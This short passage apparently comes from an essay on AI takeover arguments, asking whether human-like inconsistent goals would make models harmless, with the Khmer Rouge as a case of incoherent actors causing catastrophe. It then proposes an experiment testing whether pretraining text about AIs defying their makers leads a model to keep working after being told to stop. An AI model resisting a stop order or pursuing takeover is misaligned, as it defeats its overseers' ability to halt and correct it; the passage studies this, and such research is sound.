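If models inherit human patterns, inconsistency would not make them harmless. People seldom organize everything around one goal, as agents usually do in arguments about AI takeover. Someone who wants to be rich may still choose a divorce that costs half of their money. But inconsistent people have organized catastrophes. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, wanted a self-sufficient farming society. They emptied the cities and put people who had never farmed to work growing rice, and about a quarter of the population died from hunger, disease, overwork and killing. The regime was coherent enough to control a country, but its policies defeated its own aim. This shows that people with confused goals can do great harm. However, the regime had an army, and the example doesn't show how an AI would get comparable means.

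Researchers could test directly whether a model learns from its pretraining text to keep working after being told to stop. They would pretrain two small models on the same text, but remove accounts of obsessive scientists and of AIs that defy their makers from one model's copy. They would then give both models the same reinforcement learning on research tasks and the same order to stop. If only the model that had read those accounts looked for ways to continue, the pattern would have come from the text. If both did, the cause would more likely be the rewards, and the stories would matter much less.
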